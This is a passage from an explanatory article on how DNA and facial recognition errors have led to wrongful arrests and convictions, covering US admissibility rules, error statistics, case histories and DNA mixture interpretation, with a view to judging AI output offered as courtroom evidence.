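# Wrongful convictions and arrests from DNA and facial recognition errors, and what they imply for AI outputs as evidence

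## What does a court need to know before it trusts a technical identification?

DNA profiling and facial recognition are both used to identify unknown people. In DNA profiling, a laboratory compares genetic markers in a trace from a crime scene, such as blood, semen or a few skin cells, with the same markers in a sample from a known person. In facial recognition, software compares the face in an image, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces (the gallery) and returns the most similar ones in ranked order (the candidate list). Police have had DNA profiling since the mid to late 1980s. Every US jurisdiction admits it in court, though Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, cautions against treating all DNA methods alike. The guide is a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which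 judges consult in cases with complex technical evidence. Police mostly use facial recognition for investigative leads, which are meant to guide an investigation and not to prove guilt.

Both technologies have led investigators to the wrong people. DNA testing is better known for freeing prisoners. The Innocence Project, a US legal organisation, counted 342 people exonerated by DNA analysis by the end of July 2016, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2017). But the same review includes a 2003 conviction that rested on a DNA mistake. Someone accidentally swapped the samples of two suspects, Dewayne Jackson and his cousin Dupree Grissom, and Jackson was convicted although he was innocent. The publicly documented facial recognition errors have mostly led to wrongful arrests, a different harm at an earlier stage of a case. The stage matters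 because different people check the technical claim at each one, against different standards. The same will be true of AI output, meaning a conclusion, score, image or text that an AI system produces and a party offers in court to prove a fact.

### From lead to exoneration

The stages are easiest to follow in a hypothetical American case. Someone breaks into a house through the kitchen window. A technician swabs the window latch, a laboratory develops a DNA profile from the swab, and a search of a police DNA database turns up a man with an old theft conviction. A facial recognition search using footage from a camera across the street could also have produced his name.

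At this point the match is a lead, and only the analyst and the detective have judged it. To arrest the man, police need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he committed the crime, which is far less than proof. An officer decides alone whether they have it or asks a judge for a warrant. The judge normally sees the officer's summary and not the laboratory's data, and the suspect has no say. A prosecutor then decides whether to charge him. For a serious crime, a grand jury (a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's side) or a judge at a preliminary hearing usually reviews the charge, but only for probable cause. In federal cases, the rules of evidence on expert testimony do not yet apply.

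Most American convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials. The prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence in return for the plea, and the defendant weighs that offer against the risk of losing before a jury. If he accepts, the judge checks that the plea is voluntary and has some factual basis, but nobody has to examine the laboratory's work. The defence lawyer may have obtained the laboratory file through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side gets information the other holds, and found someone able to interpret it. If not, a false match, a report that two samples or images come from the same person when they do not, can lead to a conviction without any judge or juror having examined the science.

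If the defendant refuses a plea offer, the technical claim is finally tested in court. The trial judge first decides whether the evidence is reliable enough for the fact-finder to hear. The fact-finder, which is the jury or a judge sitting without one, then decides what happened and may convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The defence can cross-examine the analyst. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence and is chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, recounts how the US Supreme Court in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limited the prosecution's ability to avoid that cross-examination by having one expert relay another analyst's findings to the jury.

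After a conviction, an appeal court looks for legal errors in the trial. Its judges read the record without rerunning the test, and they largely defer to the trial judge's decision to admit the evidence. Exoneration, the official clearing of a convicted person on new evidence of innocence, usually takes a separate proceeding, and the new evidence can be hard to get. In 2009 the Supreme Court narrowly rejected a prisoner's claim to a constitutional right to DNA testing at his own expense, though Kaye notes that the prisoner had passed up more extensive testing before his trial. Jackson owed his exoneration partly to luck. The swap might never have been discovered if Grissom had not been convicted of a separate crime in 2010, after which investigators linked him to the old one.

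The National Institute of Justice review describes work by Jon Gould and colleagues, who compared wrongful convictions with "near misses", cases in which an innocent defendant won a dismissal or an acquittal. They found ten factors associated with conviction, including misinterpretation of forensic evidence at trial, a weak defence, prosecutors who withheld evidence and, surprisingly, a weak prosecution case. These are correlations, but several concern how well people tested the evidence, not just how good it was.

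### Source, presence and guilt

Even if the DNA on the latch did come from the man in the database, the prosecution still has to explain how it got there and show that he committed the burglary. A court can easily treat an impressive DNA match as proof of both.

Whether the DNA is the suspect's is mainly a question for the laboratory. Kaye gives three explanations for a match besides the suspect being the source: the laboratory made an error, a close relative left the DNA, or an unrelated person did. Jackson's match was a laboratory error, in which the profile may have been accurate but labeled with the wrong name. For a face, the equivalent question is whether the person in the image is the suspect or merely resembles him.

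A DNA match does not establish how the DNA reached the latch. The man may have repaired the window in the spring. He may also never have touched it, since another person can carry his DNA there, for instance after shaking his hand. Forensic scientists call this DNA transfer. With a face match, the problem is more often time and place. The match may be correct, but the camera may have recorded him walking past the house an hour before the break-in. Even his presence in the kitchen is not burglary if he is the owner's son and had permission to be there.

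Older kinds of evidence make these steps easier to see. In the National Institute of Justice review's example of a shoe print, a prosecutor has to tie the print to a shoe and the shoe to the suspect, then show that the suspect was wearing it during the crime. The review suggests, as a hypothesis that needs research, that a biological match between suspect and victim may feel more direct, so investigators look for less other evidence and jurors give the match more weight.

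### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether such evidence is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder may hear it. The fact-finder then decides its weight, meaning how much it should count. If an expert lacks adequate data, the judge should exclude the opinion so that the jury never hears it. Skipping one study in a large literature affects only the opinion's weight, and the other side can bring out the omission in cross-examination.

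The oldest American test for admitting scientific evidence comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted a scientist to tell the jury the result of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused to allow it. The appeal court agreed, holding that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that this one had not.

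Under the Frye test, judges don't have to evaluate science themselves. They need only find out what the relevant scientists think. This can work well when those scientists argue in public. In the early 1990s, several state supreme courts excluded DNA match statistics because prominent scientists disputed the population genetics behind them. Courts almost always admitted the statistics again after a National Academy of Sciences committee found the usual method generally sound in 1996. But a laboratory can misapply a generally accepted method, so a minority of courts, Kaye reports, also required that the method be properly applied in the case at hand.

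In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts and told trial judges to assess reliability themselves. It offered five factors, none of them decisive:

- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards exist to control how people use it
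- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

General acceptance had been the whole Frye test, but it became one factor among several. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) then extended the judge's duty from scientists to all experts.

The present federal rule is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In the text of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an expert opinion if the side offering it shows the court that it is more likely than not that:

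- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or determine a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

For the swab from the latch, (b) might depend on whether it held enough DNA, (c) on whether scientists have validated the method, and (d) on whether the laboratory followed the method with this sample and claimed no more than the result supported. Validating a method means testing it under conditions like those of real cases, on samples for which the testers already know the correct answer.

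A December 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, making explicit a standard that already applied. Many judges had been leaving it to juries to weigh whether an expert had enough data and had applied the methods properly, and the drafting committee called these rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules. The committee also reworded Rule 702(d), which used to ask whether the expert had applied the methods reliably, to stress that the opinion itself must stay within what the method supports. On forensic testimony in particular, the committee wrote that experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty for subjective methods and that judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

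Forensic science was part of the reason for the change. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, recalls that Eric Lander asked him whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic reliability. Lander was on PCAST, a White House science advisory council that was then reviewing forensic testimony. Capra said no, but the council's report later persuaded him that the problem was real. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) write in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* that arguably ten federal appeal circuits now apply the rule as its drafters intended. They were writing for an association of defence lawyers who often represent companies in civil suits, and their count does not show how often judges exclude forensic evidence against criminal defendants.

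The rule is a modest filter even when judges apply it correctly. The judge must find that the opinion is more likely than not reliable, which is a lower bar than finding it correct and much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The committee's 2023 note, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office text, does not require a judge to make a reliability finding if nobody objects.

The 2023 wording also binds only federal courts, while most criminal trials take place in state courts. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in March 2026, lists California and Illinois among the states that still use Frye. The District of Columbia, where the test began, gave it up in 2016, and Maryland followed in 2020. Florida's supreme court reaffirmed Frye in October 2018 and adopted Daubert seven months later. The same software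 output can therefore be subject to different tests in different states.

### An authentic record can still be wrong

Rule 702 governs experts, but a machine's record can reach the jury without one. The party offering any exhibit must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. Rule 901, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the claim is true. In practice this means enough evidence for a reasonable juror to believe the claim, whether or not the judge does. For the product of a machine, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to describe the process and show that it "produces an accurate result"; the drafters had X-rays and early computers in mind. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a written certificate to replace a live witness, as Joseph explains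 in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*.

A police employee might certify a printout as the candidate list that the department's facial recognition software returned on 3 June. Every word of the certificate could be true even if the man at the top of the list was in another city at the time of the crime. The judge applies the phrase "accurate result" at the low threshold for authentication, so meeting it does not establish that the software is reliable. Furman gives nearly the same example, of a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. If no expert testifies, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. The committee has drafted Rule 707 to close this gap, but it is not in force.

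### Error rates and odds

Judges and jurors who do ask about reliability will usually get a number in reply, and three kinds of number are easy to confuse.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which a method reports a match. Testers measure it during validation, and it holds only for conditions like those of the test, so a rate measured on sharp passport photographs is a poor guide to errors on blurred stills from a car park.

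The random match probability, which is used for DNA evidence, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same DNA profile. It does not account for close relatives, who share more DNA than strangers do, or for laboratory mistakes.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help either way, and a ratio below 1 favours the suspect. For a clean profile from a single person, a match is practically certain if the suspect is the source, and the chance that an unrelated person would match is the random match probability. If that probability is one in a million, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by one millionth, or one million. This simple calculation does not work for a DNA mixture, which is a sample containing DNA from two or more people. For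 mixtures, laboratories increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how strongly the evidence supports the proposition that a particular person contributed DNA to the sample.

A likelihood ratio is not yet the probability that the suspect is the source. To get there, one has to combine it with the odds before the test:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before the DNA result, the trace on the latch was equally likely to have come from the man in the database or from any of 500,000 other people in the city. The prior odds that it is his are 1 to 500,000. Multiplying these by a likelihood ratio of one million gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Confusing this probability with the near certainty that "one in a million" suggests is a well-known error. If other evidence had already limited the possible sources to him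 and ten others, the prior odds would be 1 to 10, and the same DNA result would raise them to 100,000 to 1. An expert can supply the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on everything else in the case, which the fact-finder assesses. In both examples, the odds concern only whose DNA it is.

If the laboratory swaps or contaminates samples often enough to report a false match in one comparison in a thousand, the chance of a reported match when the man is not the source is roughly one in a thousand, no matter how rare the profile is. The likelihood ratio drops from a million to about a thousand. With 500,000 other possible sources, the odds are then about 500 to 1 against the DNA being his.

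## How has DNA evidence helped convict innocent people?

Innocent people have gone to prison because laboratories swapped or contaminated samples. In other cases the laboratory had the right samples but misread them, or an analyst lied about the result. DNA can also reach a crime scene without its owner, so a correct result can implicate someone who was never there. A check that exposes one of these problems can miss another.

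### Swapped samples

In Dewayne Jackson's case, the swapped samples were reference samples, taken from known people, which the Las Vegas police laboratory was comparing with DNA from a 2001 robbery. Thompson (2012) explains in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, a critical survey of errors in DNA testing, that the cousin's profile matched the evidence, so the switch wrongly excluded the cousin and tied Jackson, who was innocent, to the robbery.

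Jackson faced a much longer sentence if he lost at trial, and in 2003 he pleaded guilty, so no jury heard this evidence. He served nearly four years. The cousin was later convicted in California, which put his DNA profile into an offender database, where it matched the Las Vegas evidence. Investigators then noticed that their own laboratory had already excluded the cousin and matched the same evidence to Jackson. The police admitted the mistake in 2011.

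Joseph McNeil came close to the same fate in Philadelphia in 2000. The city's laboratory reported his DNA in three samples from a rape victim, and prosecutors charged him. McNeil insisted that he was innocent and refused a favourable plea offer, but Thompson writes that his own lawyer could not conceive that the tests were wrong about three different samples. All three results came from one mistake. The laboratory had mixed up the reference samples from McNeil and the victim, so the profile it reported as his was hers and appeared in every sample from her body and clothing. An independent expert noticed discrepancies in the report, the lawyer asked for a new test of McNeil's DNA, and the laboratory withdrew its result before any trial.

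A mix-up can also happen after the laboratory has finished. In New South Wales, Australia, police entered forensic data under the wrong cases in their computers. According to Thompson, this twice produced false database matches that led to charges against the wrong person, and a court convicted one of those charged before anyone found the mistake.

Sample swaps have also cleared guilty people. London police suspected the right man fairly early in their investigation of the "Night Stalker", a serial rapist, but a switch of reference samples excluded him and implicated another man of the same name. The other man had a solid alibi, and the attacks continued for months.

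### Contamination

Contamination occurs when DNA from elsewhere gets into a sample during the investigation, whether at the scene, in a hospital or in the laboratory. If that DNA belongs to an innocent person, an analyst who finds it in the sample has read the test correctly.

Farah Jama, a young Somali-born man in Melbourne, went to prison on a result of this kind. In July 2006, nightclub staff found a 48-year-old woman unconscious in a locked toilet cubicle, and she later remembered nothing. A hospital doctor took swabs in case someone had raped her, and the police laboratory found DNA on them that matched Jama's profile in its database. Jama told police that he had never been to the club and had spent the evening with his seriously ill father, and relatives supported his account. Prosecutors had no witness who had seen him there and no evidence besides the DNA. A jury convicted him in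 2008, and the judge sentenced him to six years.

While preparing for Jama's appeal, prosecutors learned that the same doctor had examined a different woman in the same hospital unit about a day earlier. That woman had had sexual contact with Jama, which was also how his profile had reached the database. Neither the police nor the defence had asked what else had happened in the examination room. The appeal court quashed the conviction in December 2009, after he had spent about 16 months in prison. Frank Vincent, a retired judge who led an official inquiry, concluded that some of Jama's DNA had very probably moved from the first examination to the second, though he could not establish exactly how. He also doubted that any rape had taken place.

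In England, Adam Scott's case ended before trial. A man raped a woman in a Manchester park in October 2011, and a private laboratory, LGC Forensics, reported finding Scott's DNA on a swab from her. The laboratory put the random match probability at one in a billion and added that the result gave strong support to the view that Scott had had sex with the woman, which is a claim about what he did and not only about whose DNA it was. Scott lived in Devon and said he had never been to Manchester, but police charged him, and he spent about five months in custody. His phone records then placed him in Plymouth, more than 200 miles from Manchester, a few hours after the attack. The Forensic Science Regulator, the official responsible for laboratory standards, found that staff had reused a disposable plastic tray that still held traces of Scott's DNA from an unrelated case in Exeter. Prosecutors dropped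 the charge in March 2012.

The one-in-a-billion figure may well have been correct, since a random match probability leaves out laboratory mistakes such as the reused tray.

Some false DNA matches are discovered because they are implausible. The Washington State Patrol's laboratory reopened an old rape case and got a database match to someone who would have been a toddler at the time. Staff had used this person's sample for training, and it had contaminated the evidence. In Germany, police spent many hours looking for the "Phantom of Heilbronn", a woman whose DNA turned up at both murders and petty thefts, and offered a reward of 300,000 euros. The DNA came from a woman who worked for a manufacturer of the cotton swabs that police used to collect the samples. Thompson describes these cases along with reports of similar false database matches from California, Florida, New Jersey and New Zealand.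 If the Washington sample had come from a man of 50 with a criminal record, the laboratory would probably have had no reason to investigate.

### Misread results

Prosecutors in Oklahoma accused Timothy Durham of raping a young girl in 1991. Eleven witnesses, including his parents, testified that he had been with them at a skeet-shooting competition in Dallas, and he produced credit card receipts from that day. But the jury also heard that the girl had identified him and that DNA from the semen matched his. The jury convicted him, and he received a sentence of more than 3,000 years.

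Evidence from a rape often contains cells from both the victim and the attacker. The laboratory tries to separate the sperm from the victim's cells before testing, but in Durham's case it did not separate them completely. The early test it used could distinguish only a limited number of genetic types. The analyst read the victim's and the rapist's genetic variants as if they had all come from one man, and the result looked like Durham's type. Some of the sample was left, and his family could afford a retest, which excluded him and showed how the laboratory had gone wrong. He had been in prison for nearly four years.

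Josiah Sutton was 16 when Houston police arrested him for a rape in 1998. The victim had picked him out on the street several days after the attack. The police laboratory reported that his DNA matched and that the pattern would occur in only 1 in 694,000 black people. But the evidence was a mixture of DNA from more than one person. The laboratory had calculated how rare Sutton's own profile was, instead of the share of men whom the mixture could not rule out, which was around one in fifteen. A jury convicted him in 1999, and he received a 25-year sentence. In late 2002 the Houston television station KHOU had outside experts review the laboratory's work, and the resulting scandal led to a retest that excluded him. He left prison in March 2003 after about four and a half years. The DNA later led police to another man, who pleaded guilty.

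A misread DNA profile is unlikely to match one particular suspect by chance, but a false match is more likely when police search a database, because the search compares the profile with everybody on file. In a rape case in Sacramento, California, an analyst misread a swab containing two men's DNA as a mixture from a man and a woman. The resulting profile matched a man in the state database who happened to live nearby. Police had doubts about him, and a supervisor reviewed the analyst's work and found the mistake.

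### Why a second test can repeat the error

Retesting freed Durham and Sutton, but it can't resolve every doubtful DNA result. It worked in their cases because the samples were sound. The rapist's DNA was still there, and a more careful reading found it.

Suppose instead that a doctor's glove transfers a trace of an innocent man's DNA to a swab before a laboratory tests it. Ten years later, a second laboratory with better equipment and no knowledge of the case will find his DNA again. Its report will look like independent confirmation, but the two tests are independent only in how they read the swab, which was contaminated before either test. Likewise, a retest of Jama's swab could have correctly confirmed that the DNA was his.

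A retest can find contamination only if it includes material that the stray DNA never reached. If the contamination happened while a technician was handling one portion of a sample, testing an untouched portion may reveal it. Testing other items that were collected and stored separately may also reveal it. Laboratories also run blanks, which are samples that should contain no DNA, alongside the evidence, and a DNA profile in a blank is a warning. But a blank prepared in the laboratory cannot reveal contamination that happened earlier at a hospital.

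The remedy for swapped samples depends on where the swap occurred. A fresh sample from the suspect would have exposed the mistake in Jackson's case, as it threatened to do in McNeil's, but it would not help if somebody had mislabeled the evidence itself. Thompson points out that the first test sometimes uses up the whole sample, and that many defendants struggle to get a retest even when some of it remains.

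These limits are why Gary Leiterman's case remains in dispute. More than 30 years after the 1969 murder of Jane Mixer, a law student at the University of Michigan, the state police laboratory tested evidence from her body and clothes. DNA on her tights matched Leiterman, a retired nurse whose profile was in the database because of a prescription offence. A drop of blood from her hand matched a second man, John Ruelas, who was four years old at the time of the murder.

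The laboratory had handled samples from both men, in unrelated cases, around the time it worked on the Mixer evidence. Leiterman's lawyers argued that contamination explained both matches. Prosecution witnesses replied that analysts had not processed the samples together and had seen no sign of contamination. Prosecutors also had some evidence besides the DNA, including an expert's opinion that handwriting on a telephone book linked to the crime was Leiterman's. The jury convicted him in 2005. His appeals failed, and he died in prison in 2019.

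Nobody has convincingly explained how a four-year-old's blood could have got onto the victim's hand, and contamination seems by far the most likely explanation. This makes contamination with Leiterman's DNA more plausible too, since the same laboratory had both men's samples. But it doesn't prove that his DNA got there through contamination, and no court has cleared him, so his case does not belong in a count of proven wrongful convictions.

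### DNA transfer

In November 2012, robbers broke into the home of Raveesh Kumra, a wealthy investor in Monte Sereno, California, and tied him up. He suffocated. Technicians found DNA under Kumra's fingernails that matched Lukis Anderson, a homeless man in nearby San Jose with a criminal record. The DNA was Anderson's, and no laboratory had made a mistake. Prosecutors charged him with murder, which could have carried the death penalty. Anderson drank heavily and could not remember the night, and he told his lawyer that perhaps he had done it.

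Anderson's lawyer, a public defender, obtained his medical records. They showed that an ambulance had taken him to hospital, extremely drunk, a couple of hours before the attack, and that he had stayed there until the next morning. The two paramedics who had treated him were later called to Kumra's house. Prosecutors concluded that the paramedics had carried his DNA there, perhaps on a finger clip used to measure blood oxygen. The charge had been dropped by May 2013, after he had spent more than five months in jail.

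Retesting the DNA would not have helped Anderson, because it was his. He needed to prove that he was somewhere else, and he could do so only because he had been drunk enough for someone to call an ambulance. If he had slept in a doorway that night, he would have faced a DNA match with no alibi and no memory of the night to support a denial.

### Analyst misconduct

An analyst can also fabricate a match. Gilbert Alejandro went to prison in Texas in 1990 after an analyst told the jury about a DNA match that the laboratory's results did not support. Thompson lists Alejandro, Durham and Sutton as the three people in the United States who, as of 2012, had gone to prison on a false DNA match and been exonerated by further DNA testing.

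The largest recent DNA lab scandal was at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), where Yvonne "Missy" Woods analysed DNA for 29 years and testified in some of the state's best-known trials. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant, and on 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, 2026) dates her criminal conduct to between 2008 and 2023 and describes evidence that she altered or deleted quality control data.

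Much of what Woods did was hide DNA rather than invent a match. Prosecutors told The Colorado Sun (2026) that in more than 30 sexual assault cases, she allegedly deleted values and reported "No Male DNA Found" when the sample contained small amounts of male DNA or showed possible contamination. Either finding would have meant troubleshooting and retesting the sample. Woods told investigators that she had been in a hurry. A false report of no male DNA can let a rapist escape and deprive an innocent suspect of the DNA that would have excluded him.

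The CBI has identified problems in 1,045 of the more than 10,780 cases she worked on, or about one in ten. This figure covers many kinds of problem, so it is not a false match rate. Where a control value was deleted, for example, the reported match may still be right, but no one can rely on the record to check it. Colleagues had raised concerns in 2014 and again in 2018, when the bureau briefly took her off DNA work. According to the Associated Press' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), the investigation that ended her career began in 2023, when an intern noticed missing information in one of her 2018 cases.

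The murder conviction most closely tied to Woods's work is Michael Clark's. Somebody shot Marty Grisham at the door of his home in Boulder in 1994. Clark, then a teenager, had stolen cheques from Grisham and forged them, and he had once owned a gun of the type used in the shooting. Prosecutors thought the case against him was too weak to bring. In 2011 a detective sent the CBI a jar of lip balm from the scene. Woods testified at Clark's trial in 2012 that male DNA inside the jar was consistent with his and that he was a major contributor. The jury convicted him, and he received life without parole.

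After the scandal broke, the district attorney asked an independent laboratory to retest the jar. The Gazette's *Dismissal sought in Michael Clark’s second trial*, citing a defence motion, reports mixed results. What remained on Woods's original swab gave the same findings as hers. Two tests using other swabs did not, and the district attorney acknowledged that Clark was "statistically excluded". Clark's lawyer suspects contamination in the laboratory. That would fit the results, because retesting a contaminated swab would repeat the original finding, while testing a new swab from the jar would not. The DNA may instead have been unevenly spread in the jar, or little of it may have survived until the retest. The defence also alleges that the technical review of Woods's conclusions, a check that can take hours, lasted less than a minute.

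The district attorney agreed in April 2025 that the conviction could not stand, and Clark left prison on bail after more than 12 years. The prosecutor's statement, in Boulder County's *Press Release* (2025), cites the retest, claims of misconduct by jurors, and claims that Clark's trial lawyer was ineffective, though some news reports attribute the decision only to Woods's misconduct. The CBI does not count his case among the 1,045. As of September 2026, Clark had no conviction but had not been exonerated. He was awaiting a second trial, and his lawyers were trying to have the case dismissed, according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026).

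Colorado's courts have not yet settled what should happen when nobody can show that Woods tampered with the evidence. In August 2026 a judge in Weld County threw out a child sexual assault charge because of her conduct and the bureau's failure to stop it. He did not find that she had manipulated anything in that case (Axios Boulder, 2026). Boulder's district attorney objected that courts should not punish Woods and the laboratory by dismissing victims' cases. The state supreme court will hear the prosecution's appeal on 13 January 2027 (Focal News, *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal*, 2026).

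### How common are these errors?

The broadest attempt to classify forensic errors in wrongful convictions comes from John Morgan, a research consultant whom the US Justice Department's research agency hired for the purpose. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) summarises his study. Morgan started from cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of cleared American defendants, that the registry had labelled as involving false or misleading forensic evidence. This gave him 732 cases and 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines. He then sorted the errors into five types:

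- a laboratory report that misstated the scientific basis of the examination
- a wrong identification or classification, or an interpretation that implied one
- testimony that presented the results wrongly, for example by exaggerating the statistics
- an error by a judge or lawyer, such as excluding sound evidence
- evidence that police or others failed to collect, test or report

Morgan found an error connected with the forensic evidence in 635 of the cases and 891 of the examinations. The other 500 examinations appeared valid, even though the defendant was innocent. His figures for DNA and some older methods were:

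| Method | Examinations | At least one error of any type | Wrong identification or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Serology (mostly blood typing) | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |

The percentages for DNA work out to about 41 of the 64 examinations with some error and about 9 with a wrong identification or classification. In roughly half of the 64, the only recorded errors were of other kinds, such as a misleading report or a failure to test or disclose something. The 64% is therefore the share of examinations with any recorded error, not the rate of false matches. Where laboratories got the identification wrong, Morgan most often found that they had used early DNA methods that could not support reliable testing or interpretation, as in Durham's case. DNA mixtures were the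 most common source of misinterpretation.

Even the 14% is a poor guide to how often DNA testing goes wrong in general, because every case in the sample was a wrongful conviction that the registry had already flagged for its forensic evidence. The sample also included only 64 DNA examinations, so a few more or fewer cases would noticeably change the percentages. The study is more useful for identifying where the errors occur in cases that go wrong.

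DNA testing has corrected far more known wrongful convictions than it has caused. The Innocence Project had counted 375 exonerations by the time of the National Institute of Justice's 2023 article, and 21 of those people had been on death row. Many of the 375 had gone to prison because of mistaken eyewitness testimony or methods such as hair comparison. Thompson, a critic of forensic laboratories, accepts that DNA tests incriminate the right person in the great majority of cases.

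Still, the two counts don't fairly measure how often DNA evidence is right. A DNA test is an excellent way to discover that an eyewitness was wrong, but there is no comparable tool for discovering errors in DNA evidence, and a defendant with a DNA match against him will have trouble persuading anyone to look for one. Nearly every error in these cases was discovered by luck, through a cousin's later arrest, a child's profile, or an ambulance record.

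The known cases also can't be used to calculate a false match rate, because nobody knows the total number of false matches or of comparisons between different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 false matches are known from two million such comparisons. If there were no others, the rate is 1 in 100,000. If only one false match in 50 is ever discovered, the same 20 known cases imply 1,000 false matches and a rate of 1 in 2,000.

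In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote that researchers had at least roughly measured the chance of a false DNA match in some settings. Thompson replied that it cited no evidence for this, and that the only measurements he knew of came from tests of laboratories in the late 1980s. Accredited laboratories test each analyst twice a year on samples whose source is known. But the analysts generally know they are being tested, critics consider the tests too easy, and many laboratories keep the results confidential. Thompson finds more information in the internal logs where some laboratories record contamination and other mistakes. Courts and journalists have occasionally forced laboratories to release these logs. The files of one private laboratory in Maryland listed dozens of contaminated samples, counting only those its staff had noticed.

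## Why can experts and software disagree about the same DNA mixture?

Josiah Sutton's jury heard the wrong statistic for a DNA mixture, a mistake that outside experts could identify. But analysts who follow their laboratory's rules still disagree about many mixtures, because several combinations of people could have produced the same data. Software has reduced this disagreement but not eliminated it.

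### Working out whose markers are whose

A DNA profile is a list of number pairs. At certain locations on the chromosomes, a short piece of DNA repeats in a row, and people differ in how many repeats they have. Geneticists call each version an allele and name it after its number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each location, so a person might be 15,16 at one and 12,12 at the next. The laboratory copies the DNA from a sample and plots the result as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects how much of that allele was in the sample.

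DNA from one person normally gives one or two peaks at each location. Suppose that a sample from two people shows three, at 15, 16 and 17. Six pairs of genotypes (a genotype is one person's two alleles) could explain them:

- 15,15 and 16,17
- 16,16 and 15,17
- 17,17 and 15,16
- 15,16 and 15,17
- 15,16 and 16,17
- 15,17 and 16,17

Peak heights help an analyst choose. Butler, Kline and Coble (2018), in *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)*, describe two exercises that NIST, the US standards institute, ran for forensic laboratories. For the 2005 exercise, NIST mixed three parts of DNA from a person whose alleles were 15 and 16 with one part from a person whose alleles were 16 and 17. The heights of the 15, 16 and 17 peaks should then be in the ratio 3:4:1, since both people contribute to the 16. If the second person's alleles had been 15 and 17, the ratio would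 have been a similar 4:3:1. Real peak heights also differ from the expected ratios, and the ratios for this mixture varied between five commercial test kits.

With very little DNA, a test can miss an allele (drop-out) or detect one that came from neither contributor (drop-in). If one allele might be missing, the second person could have 17 and an undetected allele. Each candidate for that allele adds three pairs of genotypes, so five candidates would add 15. If the small peak at 17 is drop-in, four pairs could explain the remaining 15 and 16. Together, these possibilities raise the number of explanations at this one location from six to 25, and a third contributor would add many more.

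The copying process also produces a common false signal called stutter, a small peak one repeat short of a real allele. In a mock assault from NIST's second exercise, MIX13, the victim had two copies of allele 12 at one location, and the attacker had an 11 and a 12. The 12 peak was 1,635 units high and the 11 peak was 233. Stutter could account for about 163 of those 233 units, which would leave only about 70 for the attacker. The laboratories all had the same data and the same instructions about which peaks to count. Of 61 reports that worked out the attacker's profile and gave enough detail, 35% inferred an 11 and a 12, 38% counted the 11 but left his other allele open, 19% ignored the location, and 8% allowed for more than one genotype.

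Together, such choices can lead to very different statistics. For the 2005 mixture of three parts to one, seven laboratories reported statistics for the person who had contributed less DNA, ranging from about 1 in 435,000 to 1 in more than a quadrillion. Nearly all of the same laboratories correctly identified the main contributor's genotypes in a simpler mixture.

### Seventeen analysts and one real case

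In a gang rape case in Georgia, one attacker testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required other evidence to support his testimony. The laboratory reported that it could not exclude one of the accused men as a contributor to a DNA mixture from the victim, and that man was convicted. If the DNA result had been inconclusive, the court would probably not have allowed the testimony.

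In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave the same data to 17 analysts at another accredited laboratory. The analysts, who had almost nine years' experience on average, received the victim's and suspects' profiles and technical details such as the amount of DNA, but were not told about the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original laboratory.

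The study is good evidence that reading a mixture involves judgement, since the 17 analysts disagreed even though they worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines. It is weaker evidence of bias. Dror and Hampikian suspected that knowing about the case had influenced the original analysts, but those analysts also worked in a different laboratory, and nobody at the second laboratory was told about the case for comparison. The study also couldn't establish which analysts were right, because the mixture's true contributors weren't known, as they are in an exercise with prepared samples.

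### Three false suspects in MIX13

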